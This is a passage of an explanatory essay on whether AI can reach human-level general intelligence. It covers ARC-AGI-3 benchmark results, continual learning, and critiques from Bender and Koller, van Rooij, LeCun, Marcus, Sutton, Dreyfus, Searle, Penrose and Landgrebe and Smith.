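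Astra scored 99.9% on what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, a second harness that allows OpenAI's own memory features. Many reports compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, far above its best result on the standard harness.

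The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions.

### What the ARC scores show

The strongest result is how quickly Astra learned. On the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain faster learners even after machines could finish the games. Astra also kept notes, in its own compact shorthand, on where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. This looks a lot like the causal model-building that Lake and colleagues found missing in 2016, and it fits Botvinick's prediction that machines could learn to do this.

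But the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only what happens during the game, while Chollet's definition also requires accounting for earlier experience. OpenAI has not said how much text Astra learned from, but GPT-3's training text alone would take a person about 1,700 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. So Astra needs less experience than a typical person to learn one of these games, but it has had far more preparation than any person.

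Some of that preparation may have closely resembled the test. The foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately made them different, which limits the value of practising on the public set. A company could still train a model on many invented games of a similar type, and nobody could rule this out from the score alone.

Astra's run on the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

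ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games are small and predictable and have a fixed goal, unlike most of what people learn to deal with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a similar concern, that such a test may measure aptitude for one type of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

### Learning after release

People usually retain what they learn from a task, but language models normally don't, because their parameters stay fixed during use. A model can use what it learns in a session while the text is still visible to it, but that information is lost afterwards unless someone saves it. This is why GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, and why Karpathy named continual learning as one of the things missing from today's systems.

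Developers can't simply keep training a model on each day's conversations, because training a neural network on new material can damage what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers would also have to check the changed model for new faults.

One partial solution is test-time training, which temporarily changes a network's parameters by training it on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. This method reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the 2024 competition. It is real learning from a few examples, but it prepares the network only for that puzzle and doesn't build up a lifetime of experience.

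Another approach is to give the model a place to write things down. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others for combat and for predicting where the patrols would go. A model could save such files and reuse them, much as people use notebooks. Notes work well for rules and facts but are less useful for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging when a customer is about to leave.

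### Physical skill

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer play draughts as well as an adult but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and hard for people too. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which can't safely learn about falling by trial and error, so it is better off with some of its skill built in.

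LeCun often compares machines with a 17-year-old who learns to drive in about 20 hours. Developers of self-driving cars have used vastly more driving data. The objection to the Frostbite comparison also applies here, because the teenager has already spent 17 years learning how objects and people move. But this prior learning supports LeCun's broader point that people carry over what they know about the world to new tasks, and that machines need a way to do the same.

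By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Its system had driven millions of miles on roads and billions in simulation. It still runs only in areas that Waymo has prepared for, whereas a person can drive in an unfamiliar town the day after passing the test.

Robot hands are harder to train because data for them is scarce, as OpenAI found with its own. GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, which has no comparable record of what a hand feels when it grips something.

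The ARC results don't measure physical skill, since the foundation made the games turn-based to test reasoning and not reflexes. Several definitions of AGI also leave out physical work, including the one from Hendrycks and colleagues and the one the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel, so AI could meet them while robots were still clumsier than a small child.

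## Can learning from data alone reach human thought?

Some researchers argue that certain ways of building AI can never produce human thought, however much data and computing power they use. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this argument about learning from text alone. In 2024 a group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij offered a mathematical proof of it for systems that learn from examples to behave like people. LeCun, Marcus and the computer scientist Richard Sutton have made less formal cases against relying on ever larger language models.

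### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle learn meaning". The claim had already caused a long argument on Twitter in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a blog post about the debate. Despite the words "in principle", the claim describes a limit of the training method, because it concerns one kind of training data and not computers in general.

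By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the movements of a speaker's mouth. By meaning, they mean a relation M between expressions and what people use them to achieve:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding is the step from e to i. Their argument then goes as follows:

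1. To understand an expression is to work out what the speaker intends by it.
2. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open.
3. The training data of a language model contain only form.
4. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to connect expressions with anything outside language.
5. Therefore a language model can't learn to understand, however much text it receives.

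The third premise is true by definition, because Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems trained solely to predict text. The dispute is over the fourth, which they support with a story.

Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and message each other by underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is very good at spotting statistical patterns but knows no English and has never seen the islands. It eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

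While A only wants company, she may not notice that the octopus is answering instead of B. Then she invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but it remembers that B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!" and sends that. A may well be satisfied, because she assumes the writer meant something by the words. Finally a bear chases her, and the octopus can't help when she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. GPT-2 replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same emergency.

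The bear example only weakly supports the fourth premise. The octopus has read only two people's small talk, whereas a model trained on much of the web has read a great deal about bears, sticks and spears, and today's chatbots can give sensible advice about all three. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant because people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner that picks up general patterns can answer a message nobody has sent before, without memorising every reply.

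The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could read about coconuts forever and still not be able to pick one out of a row of objects. They compare this with cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's point that nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

Researchers who doubt that data alone is enough also point to how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and English-learning babies picked up distinctions between Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from recordings. Toddlers learn words best when they and an adult are attending to the same thing. This is good evidence about how children learn, but it doesn't show that a machine with vastly more text must also fail.

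### Replies to the octopus

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that meaning lies largely in how concepts relate to one another and doesn't require a link to objects. Someone who has never seen a dodo can understand the word by knowing that dodos were flightless birds and are extinct. Text is full of such relations, so a language model could learn them. Bender and Koller could answer that the person has at least seen other birds, and that a definition is useful only to someone who already understands some words from experience. A model may therefore learn how most words relate to one another from text alone without connecting any of them to the world.

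A second reply comes from Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. The researchers could also work out from the numbers inside the network which squares were black, white or empty. Extracting a map from a network proves little by itself, as Altmeyer and colleagues showed with a randomly weighted network. But Li and colleagues also changed the numbers that stood for a particular square, and the model's predictions changed to match the altered board.

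The model had therefore built a working representation of a situation from a record of moves, which is the kind of thing the octopus supposedly can't do. Othello is an easy case, though, because each list of moves determines the board completely, while a conversation about a catapult leaves out most of what the speakers can see. The model also learned a structure, not what a wooden disc is. Bender and Koller accept that form contains a partial "reflection" of meaning.

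Bender and Koller argued that a model that has seen only Java programs can't learn to run them, because nothing in the programs shows what they do. Colleagues objected that public code includes tests listing inputs and the expected outputs. Bender and Koller agreed that these tests provide partial grounding (a connection to something outside the text), but thought a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise them. GPT-3 learned to write working code without such help. Ordinary text also contains many accidental pairings, such as a question with its answer or a recipe with a complaint that the cake collapsed, so real training data contain more grounding than the octopus gets in Bender and Koller's thought experiment.

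Developers have also stopped relying on text alone. Bender and Koller wrote that a system could conceivably learn meaning from photographs or interaction, to the extent that these reveal what speakers intend, and they called such research exciting. Their argument therefore applies to GPT-3 but not directly to the leading models of 2026, which also learn from images, human judgements and whether their answers are correct. Adding pictures doesn't completely solve the problem, as DALL-E 2's trouble with red and blue cubes shows.

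Bender and Koller's theory is hard to test with a model's answers. They say that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. But they also discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no example translations. They write that if these became as good as ordinary translation programs, it might only mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Applying the same reasoning to every task would turn the claim into a definition of "understand", with no implications for what a machine will be able to do.

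### A proof that imitating people is too hard

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thinking is, or can be understood as, a form of computation. It follows that a program that behaves like a person could exist. They claim to prove that nobody can find one by learning from human examples in a realistic amount of time.

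They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can have as many examples as she likes, each a pair (s, b) of a situation and something a person might do in it, such as a question and an answer. The examples contain no errors or bias. She may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. There is a limit K on the size of the program she can store, but she has a guarantee that a suitable program exists. Situations and behaviours are written as strings of 0s and 1s, and n is the maximum length of a situation.

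The standard for success is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia's program A succeeds if, over situations drawn at random,

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show ten of them. A random choice would be humanlike 1% of the time, so A has to do slightly better than 1%. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d as situations grow longer. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success meets the same condition.

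The proof connects this task with an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees examples (x, y), where x is a string of n digits and y is 0 or 1, and must decide whether some small, fast program always predicts y from x, or whether no program of that size beats a coin flip by more than a margin that shrinks extremely fast as n grows. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

The two cases are very different, yet Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. A fast method for the puzzle would therefore also solve thousands of notoriously difficult problems quickly, including many in scheduling and route planning. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. By contrast, a method that needed 2ⁿ steps would take about 40,000 years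 at n = 100 on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for learning to imitate people.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as what a person did.
3. Run the method many times, test every program it produces on fresh examples and keep the best one.
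4. If the best program clearly beats a coin flip, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect predictor exists, the learning method by definition produces a program that beats chance. If no program of that size can beat chance, the method can't produce one. The four steps therefore solve the puzzle quickly. On the usual assumption, a fast solution is impossible, so Ingenia's learning method is impossible too.

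Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem and conclude from it that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human in casual tests but differ from people in an enormous number of situations. In their view, the same applies to any substantial part of thinking, such as language or reasoning. They also argue that engineers cannot build a mind in pieces, because fast methods for making the pieces and joining them would add up to a fast method for making the whole.

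### Is human behaviour an arbitrary pattern?

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof concerns learning from arbitrary data, while its conclusion is about learning from human behaviour. When the task is introduced, the examples come from human beings. In step 2 they come from Perfect-vs-Chance and could follow nearly any pattern. A method might learn human behaviour well and still be useless on such examples, in which case the proof's contradiction disappears. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method can learn everything.

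He illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with other tasks. The mathematics isn't specific to people, so the same proof would make it intractable to learn to label the pictures in ImageNet, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is trivial.

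Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner can exploit. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and people's sentences mostly follow a grammar. Guerzhoy compares the mistake of overlooking this structure to assuming that every instance of satisfiability is hard. Satisfiability is the problem of finding a way to make a set of conditions true together. It is NP-hard in general, but instances with at most two options in each condition are easy, so one has to look at a particular instance to show that it is hard.

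Van Rooij and colleagues also say that the real task is at least as hard as their result shows, because they gave Ingenia perfect data and an easy target. Guerzhoy replies that these choices made her task easier, but that they may also have made it much harder by letting the examples follow patterns no human would produce.

Van Rooij and colleagues restrict the data in one way, by requiring that some fast program can generate the examples. According to Guerzhoy, they treat this restriction as significant, but it excludes very little. A fast program can produce scrambled output that a learner could never decode, such as the results of a cryptographic function.

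Their best defence is probably another point in their paper, that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If so, human behaviour includes everything a program can do, and some of it must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy responds that people have limited working memory and may only ever carry out procedures close to known ones, whose code could be in the training data. He also thinks unlearnable behaviour would have to be interesting in itself to matter. Nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but a machine that fails at this isn't missing anything essential to human thought.

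He adds that real learning methods favour some patterns over others. A network built for images learns from them easily because its design suits them, and a good design for human behaviour may exist even if no method works for everything. He rebuts the proof but doesn't claim to have shown that such a design exists, so the question remains open.

Two further doubts don't depend on his argument. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems miss even the theorem's low standard, which would mean they beat chance by no more than a negligible margin. Their evidence is that systems that look human in easy tests differ from people in rigorous ones, but that is far from performing at chance level. A chatbot that merely answers in grammatical English does far better than one that picks strings of letters at random.

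The theorem is also about imitating people, while most definitions of AGI are about ability. AlphaGo Zero, for example, was worse at predicting professionals' moves than a network it beat at Go. Even a correct proof that machines can't learn to act like people would not rule out machines that do people's cognitive work in some other way.

### LeCun and the missing world model

Three-quarters of the respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling current approaches would lead to AGI. LeCun, Marcus and Sutton are among the best-known researchers who share this doubt, but their reasons differ.

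LeCun thinks that planning requires a model of the world that predicts the results of actions. He thinks text contains too little information about the world to provide one, so he concludes that language models will never plan well. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a system that learns mainly from video. It hides part of a scene and predicts an abstract summary of that part, because predicting every pixel would waste computation on details such as how each leaf moves in the wind. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on such systems.

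He has also argued that language models are bound to go astray in long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

(1 − e)ⁿ

This falls towards zero as n grows, however small e is. The weak point is the assumption that errors are permanent. A person writing a long report also makes mistakes, but notices many of them and goes back to correct them.

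The METR figures described earlier count against LeCun's argument. If a 16-hour software task takes a model 100,000 tokens and it succeeds half the time, his formula implies a fatal error only about once in 144,000 tokens. Either errors have become that rare or models now correct most of them, and in both cases the formula doesn't rule out long tasks.

Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games also count against the claim that a language model can't learn how an unfamiliar world works and plan in it, at least when that world is a small grid. LeCun's case is stronger on physical skill. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a model of the type he advocates, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. The result is promising for his method, but a small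 child can do far more than move objects around a table.

### Marcus and reliability

Marcus argues that the gains from scaling are an observed trend, like the steady shrinking of computer chips, and that such trends run out. In an October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, he pointed to Meta's Llama 4 and to GPT-5, which he called "just okay", as signs that the gains were fading. He also said that neural networks still often fail outside the range of their training data, a problem he first wrote about in 1998. He concludes that more data and computing power won't fix this problem.

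In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that current systems lack flexibility, generality and reliability. They describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, while the models gave firm answers even when the material included a warning that the evidence was uncertain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues infer that similar answers can come from quite different processes, as with pigeons that learn to sort photographs by whether people appear in them.

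Marcus proposes building AI systems from specialised parts and combining neural networks with other methods. "The mind is not one thing," he said in the lecture, quoting two psychologists. His favourite AI is AlphaFold 3, a DeepMind program that only predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. He suggested that AGI may not be the right goal for now.

His evidence that scaling is fading looks weaker than it did in October 2025, given Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath. Models have also helped with open questions. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026) includes a proof by ChatGPT about a simple optimisation method. The researchers had reduced their question to finding the largest number α that satisfies a certain inequality. The method needs about 1/ε^(1/α) steps to bring its error down to ε, so reaching an error of one thousandth takes about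 1,000 steps if α is 1 and 10,000 if α is 3/4.

ChatGPT proved that 3/4 works. The researchers had hoped for 1, but nothing above 0.753 turned out to be possible, so the limitation lay in their reduction rather than ChatGPT's proof. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models fail whenever they leave familiar ground. But the proof took several rounds, with the researchers pointing out errors and suggesting new directions when an approach looked hopeless. That supports Marcus on reliability, because someone without their training could not have told the good attempts from the bad ones.

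### Sutton and learning from experience

Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is the most surprising of the three, since many people cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* in favour of scaling. In it he wrote that search and learning, general methods that make use of growing computing power, have repeatedly beaten programs built on researchers' own knowledge. In 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that large language models were a dead end, and he later wrote to Marcus, "You were never alone, Gary".

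The two positions are compatible, although R&D World describes this as a reversal. A language model gets its abilities from text that people wrote, which is another way of putting human knowledge into a machine. Sutton argues that intelligence means achieving goals, so a learner must act, see what happens and adjust. A language model learns what a person would say next, and that training gives it no feedback from the world on what it says. Sutton wants to build agents that pursue rewards and keep learning throughout their existence, as animals do. AlphaGo Zero is much closer to this than GPT-3.

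Companies have since moved part of the way towards Sutton's view by adding trial and error to the training of language models, but they still begin with human text. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that better initial training on text makes every later stage easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes when it tries out ideas. Brockman has an interest in that approach, but the results of 2026 support him so far. Sutton's complaint that models don't keep learning during use still holds for ordinary products.

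The proposed remedies conflict. Marcus has long wanted engineers to consider building basic concepts into machines, which *The Bitter Lesson* warns against. LeCun wants a machine to learn its model of the world mostly by watching, with much less trial and error than Sutton has in mind. But all three think a machine could reach human thought. Marcus wrote in 2022 that machines might one day be smarter than people, and LeCun and Sutton are trying to build systems that would learn as animals and people do.

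## Do researchers argue that no computer can match a mind?

Some researchers argue that no computer will ever match a human mind. Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, said in a statement from the university that AGI is "beyond the boundary of what is even in principle achievable" by a machine. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, called the goal "in principle impossible". John Searle, whose Chinese Room argument people often add to this list, denied only that running a program is enough for understanding. He allowed that a program might behave exactly like a person.

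### How many hold this view

Probably only a small minority of researchers argue that no computer can match a mind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, at least half of the experts gave an 80% or higher chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Anyone who thought AGI impossible should have given a figure close to zero.

Belsunces Gonçalves cites five publications, by Landgrebe and Smith, Fjelland, Sublime, Jaeger and Schlereth, as disputing AGI's technical feasibility. Their positions differ. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, says that no algorithm can be an agent in the way a living thing is, but often calls AGI "extremely unlikely" rather than impossible.

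Larger groups of skeptics doubt particular methods rather than computers in general. The AAAI survey question was about scaling current methods, Bender and Koller's argument covers only learning from the form of language, and van Rooij and colleagues rule out only learning from human examples. Some titles also sound broader than the papers' claims. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) explain "why AlphaZero cannot become a general agent", a claim about one DeepMind game-playing program.

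Most people who argue that no computer could ever match a mind are philosophers. An early exception was Joseph Weizenbaum, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) computer scientist who wrote the chatbot Eliza. He argued in 1976 that computing power would never become human reason, because prudence and wisdom don't follow algorithms. Another exception is Jobst Landgrebe, Smith's co-author, who trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI company.

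| | Field | What a computer would lack | Does this limit what it can do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas (1961), Penrose (1989) | Philosophy; mathematics and physics | Mathematical insight | Yes, in mathematics |
| Dreyfus (1972) | Philosophy | Skill that comes from a body and a culture | Yes |
| Searle (1980) | Philosophy | Understanding | No |
| Landgrebe and Smith (2019 onwards) | Medicine and biochemistry; philosophy | Open-ended conversation, coping with new situations | Yes |
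| Fjelland (2020) | Philosophy of science | Causal knowledge, humanlike intelligence | Yes |
| Jaeger (2023) | Philosophy and biology | Goals of its own | Partly |

Consciousness is a separate question. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sorted 14 objections to conscious digital AI by strength. The weakest are objections only to the theory that the right computation makes a system conscious, and the strongest are arguments that a conscious digital computer is impossible. They put Lucas and Penrose's argument in the strongest group, along with Landgrebe and Smith's.

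### Dreyfus, Fjelland and the body

Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known early critic of AI. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him as a consultant in 1964, and a year later he gave it a report called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". According to Fjelland, the leaders of RAND's AI project called the report nonsense and opposed its release, but it became the most requested report in RAND's history. Dreyfus expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

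Hubert Dreyfus argued that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to state it. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the example of riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall steers towards that side, and for the same lean the curve must be four times as sharp at half the speed. Riders do this without knowing the rule, and knowing it wouldn't make them ride better. Experts who try to state the rules they follow usually perform worse, so a programmer who writes those rules down won't capture the skill. Dreyfus thought people acquire such skills by having a body and growing up in a culture, which computers don't do.

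Neural networks address the part of the argument about rules. Dreyfus was right that programmers would struggle to write expertise down as rules, but they no longer need to. Nobody can list everything that distinguishes a cat from a dog, yet a network can learn the difference from pictures. Fjelland concedes that AlphaGo handled tacit knowledge, since expert Go players can often say only that a position has "good shape".

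Fjelland replies that AlphaGo's tacit knowledge belongs to an idealised world, while people live in a material and social one. He focuses on cause and effect. Petrol prices have risen along with his age, but neither causes the other, and no amount of such data alone would show this. He argues that finding out whether A causes B requires being able to change A and see what happens to B, which computers can't do because they "are not in the world".

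His historical example doesn't entirely support him. In the 1850s the London doctor John Snow found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 households among customers of one water company, and 37 among customers of another with a cleaner source. Snow hadn't assigned anyone to a company, but he had strong evidence about the cause before he intervened because he had a good idea of what to compare.

Fjelland also argued that computers could not answer causal questions as easily as a three-year-old, and could not pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His evidence was a conversation with Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot that called a question about shaking hands "dumb" and couldn't explain why. But Mitsuku relied mainly on hand-written rules, so it was a poor guide to what learning systems would do.

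The journal accepted Fjelland's article in May 2020, the month OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges in five-minute conversations picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a character. The judges were students and people recruited online, so an expert with an hour might do better, but Fjelland had expected failures that any child could notice.

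GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 counts against Fjelland's claim about causes, since the model had to experiment to discover how each game worked. Fjelland could answer that a game on a coloured grid is another idealised world. But if he said the same about every success on a screen, his claim would only be about robots and would no longer predict anything about software.

Fjelland's strongest example comes from the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist works hard to help frightened, suicidal patients, but they all get worse. The scene makes sense only when the reader learns that his office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp. Fjelland concludes that people understand others by sharing a world with them. But Roszak's readers learn about the camp from a sentence of text, which a language model can also use. The model has no experience of fear, though the example doesn't show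 whether it needs any to give a sensible answer.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) addresses the argument that intelligence requires a body. It accepts that computers aren't embodied and that a body may be necessary for physical intuition, but denies that intelligence requires physical intuition, since a system could pursue goals in a purely digital environment. It concedes that AI will probably reach intelligence through a body first, because building a rich and consistent simulated world is hard. It also acknowledges that its conclusion depends on its definition of intelligence.

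### Searle's Chinese Room

In an argument published in 1980, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a large rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back the shapes it specifies. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running a program with the same rules would do what he does, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

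The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is like a computer's processor and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still wouldn't know what any of the words meant.

Defenders of the systems reply say this shows only that the man doesn't understand. The memorised program, they say, might amount to a second mind that uses his brain and has thoughts he can't report. Searle found this absurd, and the disagreement is mostly about how far to trust that reaction.

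In John Searle's Chinese room argument, a man runs a program by hand without understanding Chinese. There is some reason to distrust intuitions about what such a process could understand, because nobody can really imagine the man's task. GPT-3 needs roughly 175 billion multiplications, about one per parameter, for each token it produces. Someone who did one every second without a break would take about 5,500 years to produce a single token.

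Campero and colleagues point out that it is also unclear whether the argument applies only to older programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules or to any computation, including neural networks. Searle meant it to apply to any program. In 1990 he replaced the room with a gym full of people who each act as one neuron, and said that nobody in the gym would understand Chinese either.

Searle assumed in his Chinese room argument that the room's answers were perfect, so no test score from 2026 can count against the argument. It also gives no reason to think that a machine will fail at any job. Searle accepted that a machine could think. He regarded the brain as a machine and thought an artificial one with the same causal powers could understand.

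Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar argument about language models in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. He accepts that a model can pass the bar exam but says only that it "behaves as if it knows the law". He thinks calling it intelligent encourages people to give it work that needs more than plausible language, such as comforting a lonely person. He adds that current systems don't act like lawyers in some ways that matter, such as valuing truth. Later systems could make this last point out of date, because it is about behaviour.

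### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments starts from mathematics. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving statements from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) counts this result among the fundamental limits on automatic proof. For a system F, Gödel constructed a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence".

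In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result against the idea that the mind is a machine. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which rejects his conclusion, quotes his claim that it applies to "any machine which is consistent and capable of doing simple arithmetic". His argument goes like this:

1. A program that produces mathematical statements corresponds to some formal system F.
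2. If F is consistent, it can't prove G(F).
3. G(F) is then true, since it states that F doesn't prove it.
4. A person can follow this reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the program can't, whichever program one chooses.

The mistake is in step 4. Gödel's reasoning establishes only a conditional statement, in which Con(F) means that F is consistent:

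Con(F) → G(F)

F can prove this conditional too. To get from it to G(F), the person must also know that F is consistent, and Gödel showed that F can't prove this about itself if it is consistent. People are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but a programmer could add that belief to a program as an axiom. The consistency of the system Lucas needs is much harder to judge, because that system would have to capture everything a mathematician would ever accept as proved, including mistakes. Gottlob Frege, for example, spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that it contained a contradiction.

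Most logicians reject the argument for this reason. Hilary Putnam had already made the objection to a similar argument in 1960. In 1967 Paul Benacerraf concluded that Lucas had shown at most that if a person is a machine, that person can't work out which machine they are.

Penrose defended a more careful version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) uses a thought experiment to explain why it was needed. An experimenter gives a person the description of a Turing machine T (an idealised computer) and tells them that T computes everything they will say. The person could point to the sentence G(T), but the experimenter can ask whether they assert it. If they do, and T really computes everything they say, T asserts it too.

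Penrose therefore had the person reason from the assumption "I am T". A person who trusts their own mathematics must then trust T combined with that assumption, and so must accept the combined system's Gödel sentence. The system can't prove that sentence, but the person has just derived it from the same assumption. Penrose concluded that the assumption was false. The argument still requires people to know that their own reasoning never goes wrong. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that this belief leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not anyone is a machine.

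The argument doesn't identify any ordinary mathematical problem that a computer must fail at, so Astra's success on FrontierMath doesn't refute it. That success does make it harder to believe that mathematics in general requires something computers lack. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) recalls earlier, mistaken claims that no machine would "invent logical proofs" or beat a top Go professional. It still predicts that no machine will be able to compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. This limit would separate machines from people only if people could compute such a function, and nobody has shown that they can.

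### Landgrebe and Smith

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that AGI is impossible because it requires the ability to hold a human conversation and no mathematical model can capture human conversation. They set aside the question of consciousness and went "one step further" than Searle, denying that a computer could even imitate human conversation in its full generality.

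They gave three reasons. Conversations don't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model. People use language in so many ways that nobody could ever collect enough training data. And much of what speakers mean is implicit, so a learner can't recover it from the words.

Landgrebe and Smith thought that Siri and Alexa came nowhere near real dialogue, and in 2019 they were right. Their test was whether a machine could discuss an open-ended variety of topics without the human having to make special efforts. ChatGPT appeared three years later, and by late 2026 chatbots come much closer to passing this test than one would expect from Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Because chatbots still state falsehoods confidently and forget earlier conversations unless someone saves them, the two can say that full generality is still missing. But if the obstacles were as absolute as they thought,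 training on large amounts of text should not have helped this much.

Landgrebe and Smith (2022) make a more general argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that runs on a computer. Complex systems in their sense, such as the weather, keep changing, constantly take in energy, depend on their surroundings and can react very differently to tiny differences in starting conditions.

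The mathematical centre of the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history is the same as the average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate what happens when it isn't. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6:

- average over many players in one round: (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05
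- typical growth per round for one player over time: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

After 100 rounds, players who started with £100 have about £13,000 on average, but only because a few are extremely lucky. The typical player has about 50p left.

Machine learning relies on averages over past cases. Training adjusts a model f to reduce its average error on n examples, where ℓ measures how far each prediction is from the right answer:

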